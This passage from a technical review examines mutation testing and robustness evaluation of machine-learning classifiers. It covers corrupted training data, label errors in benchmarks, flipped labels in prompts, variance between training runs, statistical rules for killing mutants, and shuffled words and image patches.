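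That gap is less impressive than it looks. Selecting by test accuracy produced 20 recommendations, because classifiers often tied, while Mutation Validation produced 12. Each list included 11 suitable models. Zhang and colleagues also judged suitability partly by the shape of the models' decision boundaries. On points arranged in two rings, a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, classified essentially all of 2,000 new points correctly. Its Mutation Validation score was only 0.69, because its boundary was rectangular and wrong labels easily changed its predictions. Whether this makes it a bad model depends on whether the developer expects wrong labels.

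When Zhang and colleagues used Mutation Validation to choose settings, it was more consistent than the alternatives. For a decision tree that rates cars, it selected a depth of 7 in all ten runs, while cross-validation selected depths from 11 to 19. On CIFAR-10 it also selected the same setting all ten times, but a different setting had the highest test accuracy each time.

The score also depends on the amount of data. On two large data sets, even very deep decision trees resisted fitting the wrong labels, so the score did not fall as the trees grew more complex. None of the 18 data sets consisted of text. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to a test set, which seems right. Developers can use it to spot when a simpler model might do as well, but it can't show how the model will perform on data that differ from the training data.

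### Wrong values in a table

In *Testing the Robustness of Machine Learning Models Through Mutations*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and Merayo (2024) left the correct answers unchanged and corrupted the rest of the training data. Their models predict the hourly traffic on a main road in Madrid 12 hours ahead. This is regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, so only the study's method is useful for testing classifiers.

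Méndez and colleagues corrupted 500, 5,000 or 20,000 of the 847,152 cells in the training table (0.059%, 0.59% or 2.36%). They introduced four kinds of error in equal numbers: misplaced decimal points, reversed signs, wrong digits, and missing values filled in with zero, the previous value or an average. They then retrained five models and measured how much their prediction errors grew.

The damage affected a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the least. Its average error rose noticeably only at the largest amount of damage, by 2.0%. The error of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, rose by 4.3% with 5,000 damaged cells and by almost three times as much with 20,000. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, did worst and deteriorated even with 500 damaged cells. Two versions of the LSTM with more elaborate designs did better.

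The percentages measure only how much each model got worse, and linear regression predicted the traffic poorly even before the damage. The number of runs was small, with ten for the mildest damage and four for the others. One of the networks did better with 5,000 damaged cells than with 500, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were about as large as some of the effects. About 10% of the attempted changes left the data unchanged, for example when a zero replaced a zero.

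A useful way to test classifiers is to damage the training data by several known amounts, retrain every candidate, and compare how quickly each one deteriorates. Damaging the inputs of a finished model is a different test, which *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) performs with missing values.

### Label errors that are already there

So far the tester has planted the errors, but real data sets already contain many. Errors in the test set can make a better model appear less accurate than a worse one.

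Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and 100 of them have wrong labels:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 900 correctly labeled images | 870 | 860 |
| Gives the true answer on the 100 mislabeled images | 90 | 60 |
| Gives the wrong label on the 100 mislabeled images | 5 | 35 |
| Reported accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Model X is actually four points better than Model Y, but Y scores two points higher on the test. Y could get this advantage by learning from training data with the same labeling mistakes as the test data, since memorizing those mistakes raises its test score.

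In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets and showed that label errors can change model rankings. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a relabeling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Another relabeling gives 15.7%. The two relabelings agree about whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the measured error rate depends partly on who checks the labels. Only 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set are wrong.

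The errors are concentrated among the images that models most often misclassify. Guo ran 66 classifiers and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those that the relabelers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label. This is a problem for benchmarks that select images that models fail on, such as ImageNet-Hard. In that benchmark, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

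The ranking changed only modestly, though, when Guo rescored models on those images with corrected labels. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places, and the best model's accuracy changed by one point. Changes this small matter to a developer choosing between two models with similar scores, but they wouldn't make a bad model look like a good one.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found worse label errors in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best model still has a reported accuracy of 98.8%.

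If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong and the model matches 98.8% of all the labels, it must match wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the test set, which is almost nine in ten of the errors. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 90.7%. The model has probably learned the collection's labeling mistakes, which is easier because 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Some rival models differ by only 0.19 percentage points, a gap far too small to be meaningful with this many wrong labels.

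A model's agreement with wrong labels can therefore be evidence about how it was trained. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged suspicious items in language model benchmarks, and 81% of them were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land takes this as a sign that the model may have seen the benchmark in training or been tuned too closely to it.

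Datasets that compare chatbot answers also contain label errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the HH-RLHF test set, in which people chose the better of two answers. A language model checked 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 and judged 191 of the labels to be wrong. That is 2.2% of the whole set, and the true share is probably higher because the other pairs were not checked. The count is uncertain, though, because a language model made the judgments and which answer is better is partly a matter of taste.

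### Wrong labels in a prompt

Label errors take less computation to test in a language model's prompt, where a wrong label among the examples can change a prediction without retraining. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) built a mutation-testing tool on this idea in *MILE*. They gave three language models 20 labeled examples of each of five text tasks, such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. They made 20 changed prompts with each of six operators. The label-error operator flips the label of only one of the 20 examples.

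The table shows how often a model answered a test question correctly with the original prompt but incorrectly with at least one of the operator's 20 changed prompts, averaged over the models and tasks.

| Change to the examples in the prompt | Questions affected |
|---|---|
| Reorder all 20 examples | 58.8% |
| Flip one label | 52.4% |
| Replace one label with the symbol "&" | 35.8% |
| Insert two extra copies of one example | 25.3% |
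| Replace one example with a translation exercise | 23.1% |
| Cut one example's text in half | 13.2% |

A wrong label did more harm than a meaningless one, just as mislabeled training images did more harm than missing ones. The 52.4% figure counts every question that failed with at least one of the 20 prompts. The average flipped label therefore spoiled somewhere between 2.6% of the answers, if each affected question failed with only one prompt, and 52.4%, if each failed with all 20.

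Wei and colleagues use the changed prompts to grade test sets. A test set drawn evenly from all classes killed 67.6% of the mutants on average, compared with 44.2% for test sets that drew half their questions from a single class. They treat a higher percentage as a sign of a better test set, but it should worry anyone who wants to rely on the language model.

Some of the instability also comes from models that couldn't do the task. One model was right 35.6% of the time when deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing, which is worse than random guessing. The film-review results are more trustworthy, because two of the models got over 92% right with the original prompt.

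All three models date from 2023 and have about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Newer studies mostly flip all the labels at once, which amounts to teaching the model a new rule. The models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) could learn such rules, such as swapping "hate" and "non-hate", and improved with more examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, and retraining the model on the flipped labels worked much better.

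These results suggest that language models rely heavily on what the label words already mean. Wei and colleagues labeled film reviews with left and right arrows instead of words, so only the examples showed which arrow meant "favorable". One wrong label in 20 would probably do less harm if the labels were "positive" and "negative". A tester can easily check this by running the same flips with both kinds of label.

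## Shuffled training data and chance differences between training runs

DeepMutation's data shuffle operator retrains the model on the same examples in a different order. Order can affect the result because the training program adjusts the network's weights a little after each batch of, say, 64 examples. A different order produces different adjustments, and so slightly different final weights.

Most training programs reshuffle the data before each pass. If the mutation operator shuffles the data first, the program shuffles them again, so the mutant is effectively a second run of the original.

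Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella tested 20 operators from DeepMutation and MuNN in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*. They used two MNIST models, two CIFAR-10 models and one model that steers a simulated car. Seventeen operators produced mutants that the tests could kill at some setting. The other three, data shuffle, data repetition and changing the biases, did not. All five models ran on Keras, a software library that reshuffles training data by default, which probably explains why data shuffle had no effect.

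Researchers disagree about whether shuffling the training data should change a model. Xie and colleagues listed it in 2011 among the changes that should make no difference, but Ma and colleagues later listed it as a fault. None of the 35 operators that Humbatova and colleagues derived from real faults shuffles the training data. Still, a mutant that shouldn't differ from the original is useful as a control. If a rule for killing mutants often kills this one, the rule is picking up chance differences.

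### When the order is a real fault

The order of the training data seriously harms training when the data are sorted by class and the program doesn't reshuffle them. In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues used 5,331 favorable and 5,331 unfavorable film reviews. If a file listed all the favorable reviews first and the program read it in batches of 50, the network would see about 107 favorable batches and then about 107 unfavorable ones in each pass. During the second half, it could reduce its errors by answering "unfavorable" every time, so it would tend to forget what it learned in the first half.

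The test results may not reveal the fault. If the program sets aside the last tenth of the same file for testing, every test review is unfavorable, so a classifier that always predicts "unfavorable" scores 100%.

To introduce the fault of training on data sorted by label, a tester has to sort the data, turn off reshuffling and retrain. The shuffle operator can't introduce this fault, because shuffling a sorted file removes it, and the mutant does better than the original model.

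### How much identical runs differ

Jia and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues, who trained six popular networks on three data sets. Identical training runs differed in accuracy by around 10%.

The differences are much smaller for MNIST. Kim and colleagues, who developed MuFF, trained the same MNIST network 20 times and applied DeepMutation++'s operators to each copy. The layer-removing operator has no effect on this network, so its 20 mutants behaved exactly like the 20 originals. Even so, 0.99% of the training images, or about 590, were classified correctly by some copies and incorrectly by others. All of these differences must come from training.

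Adding mild noise to the weights of the 20 copies raised the disagreement to only 1.11%. The disagreement among noisy mutants of a single copy was 0.28%, so training the network again changed more predictions than adding the noise did.

This is why one changed prediction can't count as a kill when the tester retrains the model. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 100 of them are unsettled, meaning that a second run has a 5% chance of getting each one newly wrong. The chance that the second run makes at least one new mistake is

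$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

If one new mistake were enough to kill a mutant, almost every mutant made by shuffling the training data would be killed. DeepMutation counts killed classes, which is stricter but still not strict enough. If the images whose classification varies between training runs are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has a 40% chance of containing a new mistake. Retraining an unchanged model would therefore produce a mutation score of about 40%.

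Comparing the accuracy of one original and one mutant isn't reliable either. Jia and colleagues planted 1,832 bugs in the code of a film-review classifier and the libraries it uses. More than half of the buggy versions ran without visible errors, and most of those had about the same accuracy as the clean version. One bug seemed to raise the classifier's accuracy above that of most clean runs, but it only sent the program down a different branch that returned the same result. The advantage disappeared when Jia and colleagues ran the buggy version ten more times.

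### The statistical kill

DeepCrime compares 20 trained instances of the original model with 20 of the mutant, using a rule from Jahangirova and Tonella. Under this rule, a test set kills the mutant if the difference in accuracy passes two checks.

The first check uses a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. It must be below 0.05. The other uses an effect size called Cohen's $d$, which compares the difference with the ordinary variation between runs:

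$$d = \frac{\bar a_O - \bar a_M}{s}$$

Here $\bar a_O$ and $\bar a_M$ are the average accuracies of the originals and the mutants, and $s$ is the standard deviation among runs of the same model. Jahangirova and Tonella require a $d$ of at least 0.2, and DeepCrime requires 0.5.

The following example uses invented accuracies and only five copies of each model. The p-values come from a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages.

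| Model | Accuracy in five runs (%) | Average | $d$ | p-value | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0, 97.2, 96.9, 97.1, 97.3 | 97.1 | | | |
| Mutant A | 96.1, 96.4, 96.2, 96.0, 96.3 | 96.2 | 5.7 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| Mutant B | 96.8, 97.2, 97.0, 97.1, 96.9 | 97.0 | 0.63 | 0.35 | No |

Every copy of Mutant A does worse than every copy of the original, so the tests kill it. Mutant B is 0.1 points worse on average, but a difference that small often arises by chance in five runs. Someone who trained each model only once might have got 97.3% for the original and 96.8% for Mutant B and concluded that the mutation did harm, or got 96.9% and 97.2% and concluded that it helped.

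Mutant B might still be slightly worse than the original. If the averages and the standard deviation stayed the same over 40 runs of each model, the p-value would fall to about 0.006 and the tests would kill the mutant. With thousands of runs, even a difference of 0.01 points would have a small p-value. The minimum effect size is meant to exclude such trivial differences.

With the usual 20 copies of each model, the minimum effect size doesn't exclude any differences that pass the p-value check, because a difference needs a $d$ of about 0.64 to get a p-value below 0.05. DeepCrime's minimum of 0.5 would begin to exclude differences at a little over 30 copies, and the minimum of 0.2 at almost 200.

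Jahangirova and Tonella compared their statistical rule with a simpler one that kills a mutant when its accuracy drops by more than a fixed amount. When they deleted a growing share of the zeros from MNIST's training data, the statistical rule detected the loss once 75% were gone. A one-point threshold did not detect it until 99% were gone, when 21 of 25 runs crossed the threshold. When they mislabelled 5% or 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, some runs also crossed the threshold, although the statistical rule found no reliable difference below 25%.

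Most changes to the training data had to reach 25% before the tests could reliably detect them, and the smallest change tried was 5%. Ma and colleagues changed only 1% of the data in their experiment, so many of the new mistakes they counted may have been ordinary variation between runs. (DeepCrime's lower limit of about 3% for label errors applies to the training images, which react more strongly to such changes.)

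### Adding tests can revive a mutant

In ordinary mutation testing, extra tests can never bring a dead mutant back. The statistical rule lacks this property, called monotonicity.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, demonstrated the problem on MNIST. They trained 20 original models and 20 mutants that used a different batch size, then enlarged the test set from 100 to 10,000 images in steps of 100. A mutant that was killed with 800 test images survived with 900.

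They explain that the added images may be easy for both models or hard for both, which reduces the relative gap between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every copy classifies an added image correctly, the difference between the averages and the variation between runs shrink by the same factor, leaving $d$ and the p-value unchanged. Images on which copies of the same model disagree can lower $d$, because they add variation without adding to the difference. Images that the mutants happen to classify better than the originals can also lower it.

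For example, suppose the originals make 20 mistakes on average and the mutants 21.4, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With 20 copies of each, the p-value is about 0.03, so the tests kill the mutant. Now suppose the test set gains 100 images. Every copy gets 92 of them right and has an even chance of getting each of the other eight right. The average difference is still 1.4 mistakes, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.4 and the p-value to about 0.08, so the mutant survives.

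Jahangirova and Tonella's 2019 results contain a similar oddity. For one CIFAR-10 model, a random 5% of the test images scored 65%, while a random 50% scored only 57%. This contradicts their statement that the larger sample always scored higher, though it doesn't strictly violate monotonicity, because the smaller sample may not have been part of the larger one.

### Testing each image separately

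Kim and colleagues propose to apply a statistical test to each image instead of to the accuracy on the whole test set. For each one, they count how many copies get it right:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 originals | 17 | 3 |
| 20 mutants | 11 | 9 |

Fisher's exact test, designed for small tables like this, gives a p-value of 0.082, so this image doesn't kill the mutant. If 18 originals had been right, the p-value would have been 0.031 and the image would have killed it. A test set kills a mutant if at least one of its images does. Adding images can't change the table for an existing image, so it can't reverse a kill.

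Programmers who copy the p-value formula that Kim and colleagues print will get the wrong value. The formula gives only the probability of this exact table, 0.034, which would wrongly count as a kill. The correct p-value, 0.082, also includes the probabilities of all other tables that are at least as unlikely.

The new rule also has a more basic weakness: it tests thousands of images separately, so some can show a "significant" difference by chance. Suppose 100 of the test images are so ambiguous that every copy has an even chance of classifying each one correctly. Even if the mutant is identical to the original, about two of those images will probably show a significant difference, and one is enough to count the mutant as killed. Kim and colleagues don't discuss a correction for this.

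They do count the killing images, mainly to compare test sets that kill the same mutants, and they let the tester require more than one, but they don't say how many. A tester could set this number by counting how many images "kill" a shuffle mutant and requiring clearly more than that for the other mutants.

The repair doesn't reduce the amount of training, because it still requires training many copies of the original and of each mutant. Kim and colleagues had not yet evaluated it on a range of models when they proposed it.

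### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. If a mutation's true effect size is 0.64, an experiment with 20 copies of each model will kill the mutant only about half the time, so two testers who follow the same procedure correctly could reach opposite conclusions.

In 2023, Florian Tambon and colleagues proposed probabilistic mutation testing to deal with chance differences between training runs. The method estimates how likely a mutant is to be killed instead of relying on the result from one fixed set of runs. A more precise estimate takes more computing time.

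DeepCrime also calculates a killing probability, but for single inputs. It pairs each of the 20 originals with a mutant and counts the pairs in which the original is right and the mutant wrong. If that happens in six of the 20 pairs, the estimated probability is 30%. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from about 16% to 48%. Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial, meaning that almost any input would kill it, if its average killing probability over the training data is at least 90%.

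### MuFF's stability check

Chance also affects mutants made by editing a trained model, because the tool picks the weights or neurons at random and the same training program could have produced many other models to edit. The gap of 44 percentage points between two mutants of one MNIST model grew to 63 points when Kim and colleagues applied the same operator to two separately trained models.

MuFF therefore makes several mutants at each setting and checks whether their average accuracy has settled down:

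1. Train 20 copies of the original model.
2. Apply the operator once to each copy, which gives 20 mutants.
3. Calculate the relative standard error, $s/(\bar a\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of mutants, $\bar a$ their average accuracy and $s$ the standard deviation.
4. If the result is above 5%, make 20 more mutants and check again, up to a total of 100.
5. If the average is still unstable, try a milder change.

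Once the average is stable, MuFF applies the statistical kill and continues its search for the mildest change that the training data can detect.

On the MNIST and speaker-recognition classifiers, MuFF's operators never needed more than the first 20 mutants to stabilize, while DeepMutation++'s operators needed between 20 and 56 on average. The improvement in stability was modest for these classifiers but much greater for the model that steers a car, which predicts a number. On that model, MuFF's two operators needed 21 and 29 mutants, while DeepMutation++'s operators for weights and neurons needed 84 to 105. Kim and colleagues counted a failure to stabilize as 120.

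A 5% limit is also very lenient. Twenty mutants with an average accuracy of 97% can pass even with a standard deviation of more than 21 percentage points. The check therefore catches only very large variation, and the statistical kill criterion has to account for the rest.

DeepCrime's retrained mutants can be unstable too. On the two classifiers, the unstable mutants were made by removing an activation function or changing the loss function, which measures the network's mistakes during training. All the mutants with changed training data were stable.

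### Computing cost

The statistical kill multiplies the number of training runs. Testing ten settings of one operator with 20 copies each takes 200 runs, plus 20 for the original. On one machine, that is under four hours if a run takes a minute, but more than seven months if it takes a day.

*TEASMA* (2023), which introduces a method for judging test sets, reports that DeepCrime's analysis of one small MNIST network took more than 123 hours. *TensorMutation* recounts that the same analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which was about 150 times faster.

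MuFF is faster than DeepCrime but slower than DeepMutation++. On average it was 61 times faster than DeepCrime, but the difference depends heavily on how long the model takes to train. Making one MNIST mutant took 204 seconds with MuFF and 1,212 with DeepCrime, so MuFF was only six times faster, while for speaker recognition it was 73 times faster. DeepMutation++ took 13 seconds for MNIST and 19 for speaker recognition because it doesn't check whether its mutants are stable or useful.

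Ghanbari and Tavakkol developed DM# to reduce the time needed to test finished mutants. It runs each mutant on a few inputs, groups mutants with similar outputs, and fully tests only one from each group. In their experiments, it saved 28% of the testing time and changed the mutation score by 0.72% on average. It saved 47% on a film-review classifier, with a 1.9% error in the mutation score.

*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* introduced Mure in 2026, which gives exactly the same score as full testing. If a mutation affects only the later layers of a network, the earlier layers produce the same values as in the original. Mure calculates those values once and reuses them for every mutant with the same unedited layers. The table compares Mure with DM# and with a method that tests only inputs near the decision boundary. The averages cover seven models.

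| Method | Average time saved | Average error in score | Time saved on film reviews | Error on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mure | 44.5% | 0% | 17.9% | 0% |
| DM# | 63.6% | 3.3% | 56.6% | 2.3% |
| Inputs near the boundary | 89.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% | 0.1% |

DM#'s figures are higher here than in its own study, which used a different set of models and machines with graphics cards. An average error of 3% to 5% is tolerable for a quick check, but the largest errors were 12.9% for DM# and 19.1% for the boundary method. Errors that large could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets.

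None of these methods reduces the computation needed for retraining. Both studies tested only mutants made by editing a trained model. DM# could also group retrained mutants, but the developer would have to train them first. Mure would normally have nothing to reuse, because retraining changes the early layers too.

*TensorMutation* tries to avoid retraining by predicting the changed weights. Its network learned from 25,252 pairs of original models and retrained DeepCrime mutants, all of which had to be trained first. So far it works only on simple fully connected networks. On 12 models with real faults, its mutants resembled the faults significantly more closely than DeepMutation++'s did. Encouragingly, they did not differ significantly from DeepCrime's in this respect, but they also did not differ significantly from random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance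 comes from what the tool learned and how much from the size of the changes.

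## When a changed input should keep its label

When a tester changes an input, a changed prediction is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that changes its prediction from 6 to 9 is correct.

### Metamorphic relations

The tester who checked the sine program relied on the rule that sin(π − x) = sin x. A rule like this, which links a change of input to the expected change of output, is a metamorphic relation. For a classifier $f$ and an operator $T$ that changes the input $x$, it has the form

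$$f(T(x)) = g(f(x))$$

where $g$ gives the new label that should follow from the old one. An operator is label-preserving if the label should stay the same, so that $g(y) = y$. It is label-changing if the label should change in a known way, as with the half-turn of a 6, where $g(6) = 9$. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, give an example from text: replacing "love" with "hate" in "I love pizza" should turn a favorable prediction into an unfavorable one.

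The formula contains only predictions, so a tester can check it on images that nobody has labeled. A violation then shows that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, but not which one. A classifier can also satisfy the relation by making the same mistake twice, for example by classifying both a stop sign and a darker copy of it as a speed limit sign. Testers who have labels can avoid both problems by starting with images that the classifier gets right.

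Rotating handwritten digits by 180 degrees shows how much one operator's effect can vary within a data set. A 0, 1 or 8 keeps its label, while a 6 becomes a 9 and a 9 becomes a 6. A 3, 4 or 7 is no longer a digit, and a 2 or 5 may keep its label, depending on the handwriting. The classifier must still output one of the ten digits for an upside-down 4, even though none is correct.

A label also stops applying when an operator darkens a photograph until it is black. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that the lighting operator of the testing tool DeepXplore turned some images almost completely black or white. A changed prediction for such an image is not evidence of a fault in the classifier.

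In text, a single word can reverse the correct label. If an operator deletes a random word from "This film is not good", it has a one in five chance of removing "not" and making the review favorable. The average review in the IMDB collection of film reviews has 234 words. At that length, the chance of deleting one particular "not" is 0.4%, and the rest of the review would probably still make the critic's opinion clear.

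### One operator, two tasks

Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 41 text operators and judged whether each changes a text's sentiment label (favorable or unfavorable) or its topic label. They classified 28 as preserving both labels, four as changing both, and nine as changing only the sentiment. The table shows some of the operators.

| Change to the text | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | Stays | Stays |
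| Replace a word with its opposite | Changes | Stays |
| Add a positive or negative phrase | Changes | Stays |
| Add or remove a positive or negative emoji | Changes | Stays |
| Add or remove a negation | Probably stays | Stays |
| Delete a word | Probably stays | Stays |
| Join two texts from different classes | Becomes a mixture | Becomes a mixture |

For joined texts, the expected answer is split in proportion to length, such as 35% unfavorable and 65% favorable. Other tasks would need more columns. For example, inserting random words into a sentence usually preserves its topic but not whether it is grammatical.

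Some entries depend on the text as well as the task. Adding a positive phrase can change the label of an unfavorable review but not that of a favorable one. The table treats negation as keeping the label, which is reasonable for the review collections Harel-Canada and colleagues use, because these average between 74 and 234 words per text and one negation rarely reverses a review that long. Negation can change the label of a shorter text, as in their example "You are not a good person." A tester who applies the same table to one-sentence reviews will therefore count many correct predictions as errors.

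Harel-Canada and colleagues also class the operator Concept2Sentence as label-preserving, but it is a more doubtful case. It picks out the words that matter most for a text's label and has a language model write a new sentence around them. A classifier that got 99.3% of the original film reviews right scored 90.0% after pairs of randomly chosen label-preserving changes, but only 65.2% on the rewritten sentences. The classifier may have misjudged the new sentences, or many of them may no longer have expressed the critic's opinion, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

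Harel-Canada and colleagues defend their label-changing operators by pointing out that training on the changed texts improved accuracy on ordinary ones, which it probably wouldn't have done if the new labels were mostly wrong. By that standard Concept2Sentence does poorly. Adding its sentences to the training data helped when there were only ten original examples per class, but lowered accuracy on all six data sets when there were 200 or 2,500.

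### Shuffled words

Shuffling the words within a sentence is a useful test case because people disagree about the correct label afterwards. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things, so a classifier that treats them alike is ignoring word order, and its unchanged prediction can be a fault.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in pairs of sentences from inference tests. In these tests, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They made 100 versions of each pair, with no word in its original position. RoBERTa, a leading language model at the time, correctly labeled 90.6% of the original pairs in MNLI, a standard collection. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave at least one of the 100 shuffled versions the original pair's correct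 label.

The 98.7% figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because a model that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. The averages are more informative. Among pairs that RoBERTa originally got right, it also labeled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy over all the shuffled versions works out at about 67%. Shuffling clearly reduced accuracy, but the model still chose the right label far more often than it should have if the sentences had lost their meaning.

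Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. One got 58% right and the other 38%, so the correct answer was hard for people to find. This doesn't show that RoBERTa reads shuffled text better than people do, because the sample contained only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) compared six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, each with two possible answers. They used only examples that the models got right, with equal numbers of each answer, and shuffled one sentence in each example. They also tried swapping just two nouns. The table converts their accuracies into prediction-change rates, averaged over three models.

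| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 49.3% | 28.3% |
| Does the text imply this sentence? | 24.3% | 14.1% |
| Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| Is this film review favorable? | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 10.6% | 5.7% |

The rate was highest on the task that the models handled best. Shuffling makes nearly every grammatical sentence ungrammatical and leaves ungrammatical ones ungrammatical. Half the sentences were grammatical, so a perfect model would change its answer for about 50% of the examples. Pham and colleagues describe the result as accuracy falling to near chance because they scored the shuffled sentences against the old labels.

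The rates for questions and film reviews are almost equal but call for opposite interpretations. A scrambled question has no clear meaning, so Pham and colleagues argue that a good model should answer "not the same". That would again give a rate of about 50%, so 16.8% is far too low. But most readers would still call a film review favorable if they saw "thrilling" and "performances" in the wrong order, so by their judgment the 16.0% consists mostly of errors.

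Swapping two nouns is a clearer test because the sentence usually stays grammatical but its meaning changes. Pham and colleagues, for example, turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models changed their answer for only 13.1% of the questions altered in this way. The tester still has to check the sentences, since swapping the nouns in "Tea and coffee are cheap" doesn't change the meaning.

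Developers can train a model to notice shuffling. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled pairs, the share of pairs with at least one shuffled version classified "correctly" fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't suffer. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third, so RoBERTa had probably learned to recognize shuffled text and give it a fixed answer. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) instead adds a label, "invalid", for shuffled text. Shuffling then becomes a label-changing operator with a known result, which removes the dispute about the right answer.

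### Word order in newer models

The models in those experiments date from before 2021, and the results reflect the tasks as much as the models. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual relatives of the same models on filling in a hidden word. They got 44.3% and 32.5% right on intact sentences and almost none on fully scrambled ones. Scrambling had this effect even in Russian, where word endings carry much of the information that English conveys by word order. Models of this type can evidently use word order when the task requires it.

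Recent studies of large language models mostly shuffle something other than the text to be classified. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models represent the same sentence internally. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received the intact sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. Scrambling made almost no difference in the models' first layer, but its effect grew in later layers. The models' internal representations therefore depend on word order, although a change in representation needn't change the predicted label.

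*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that language models given written-out reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, still gave the right answer 62% to 90% of the time when all the words were in random order. When the shuffling broke words into pieces, two models got only 1.3% and 3.3%, and when random words replaced the originals, accuracy was at most 2.7%. This is evidence that current models can extract a lot of information from shuffled words, but finding the answer in finished reasoning is easier than judging whether the reasoning is sound.

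*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that language models often explained scrambled set expressions correctly but failed to restore their order. It used set expressions because each has only one conventional order, whereas an ordinary scrambled sentence may have several valid ones. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconstructed the original sentence.

The right answer is much clearer when a tester rearranges the parts of a prompt but leaves the sentences intact. The correct option in a multiple-choice question stays correct wherever it appears in the list. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that this kind of reordering almost always lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. These changed predictions are errors, though the same models might be right to change their answers when the words themselves are scrambled.

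### Shuffled image patches

The equivalent operation for images cuts a photograph into square patches and rearranges them. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) did this to ImageNet photographs in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* and found that vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighboring regions, while vision transformers divide it into patches and can relate any patch to any other.

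The transformers' accuracy on shuffled images peaked when the shuffled patches matched the 196 patches that the transformer uses. Each patch then stays whole and only changes position, while other grids cut across the patches. A tester who compares two networks with one patch size may therefore be measuring how well that size suits each network.

Researchers disagree about whether the transformers' stability on shuffled images is good. Naseer and colleagues list it among the transformers' strengths. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) treats it as a weakness, because people can't recognize the object in these images, so the model must be using clues that people don't. In the paper's experiments, a transformer trained only on such images was less robust on other altered photographs.

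Xia, Wang and Li (2026), in *SDCD*, also call it a weakness and attribute it to texture, such as patches of fur that suggest a cat. This seems to contradict Naseer and colleagues, who found that transformers rely on texture less than convolutional networks do. They could both be right if a network uses an object's shape when it is intact and relies on texture when shuffling has destroyed the shape.

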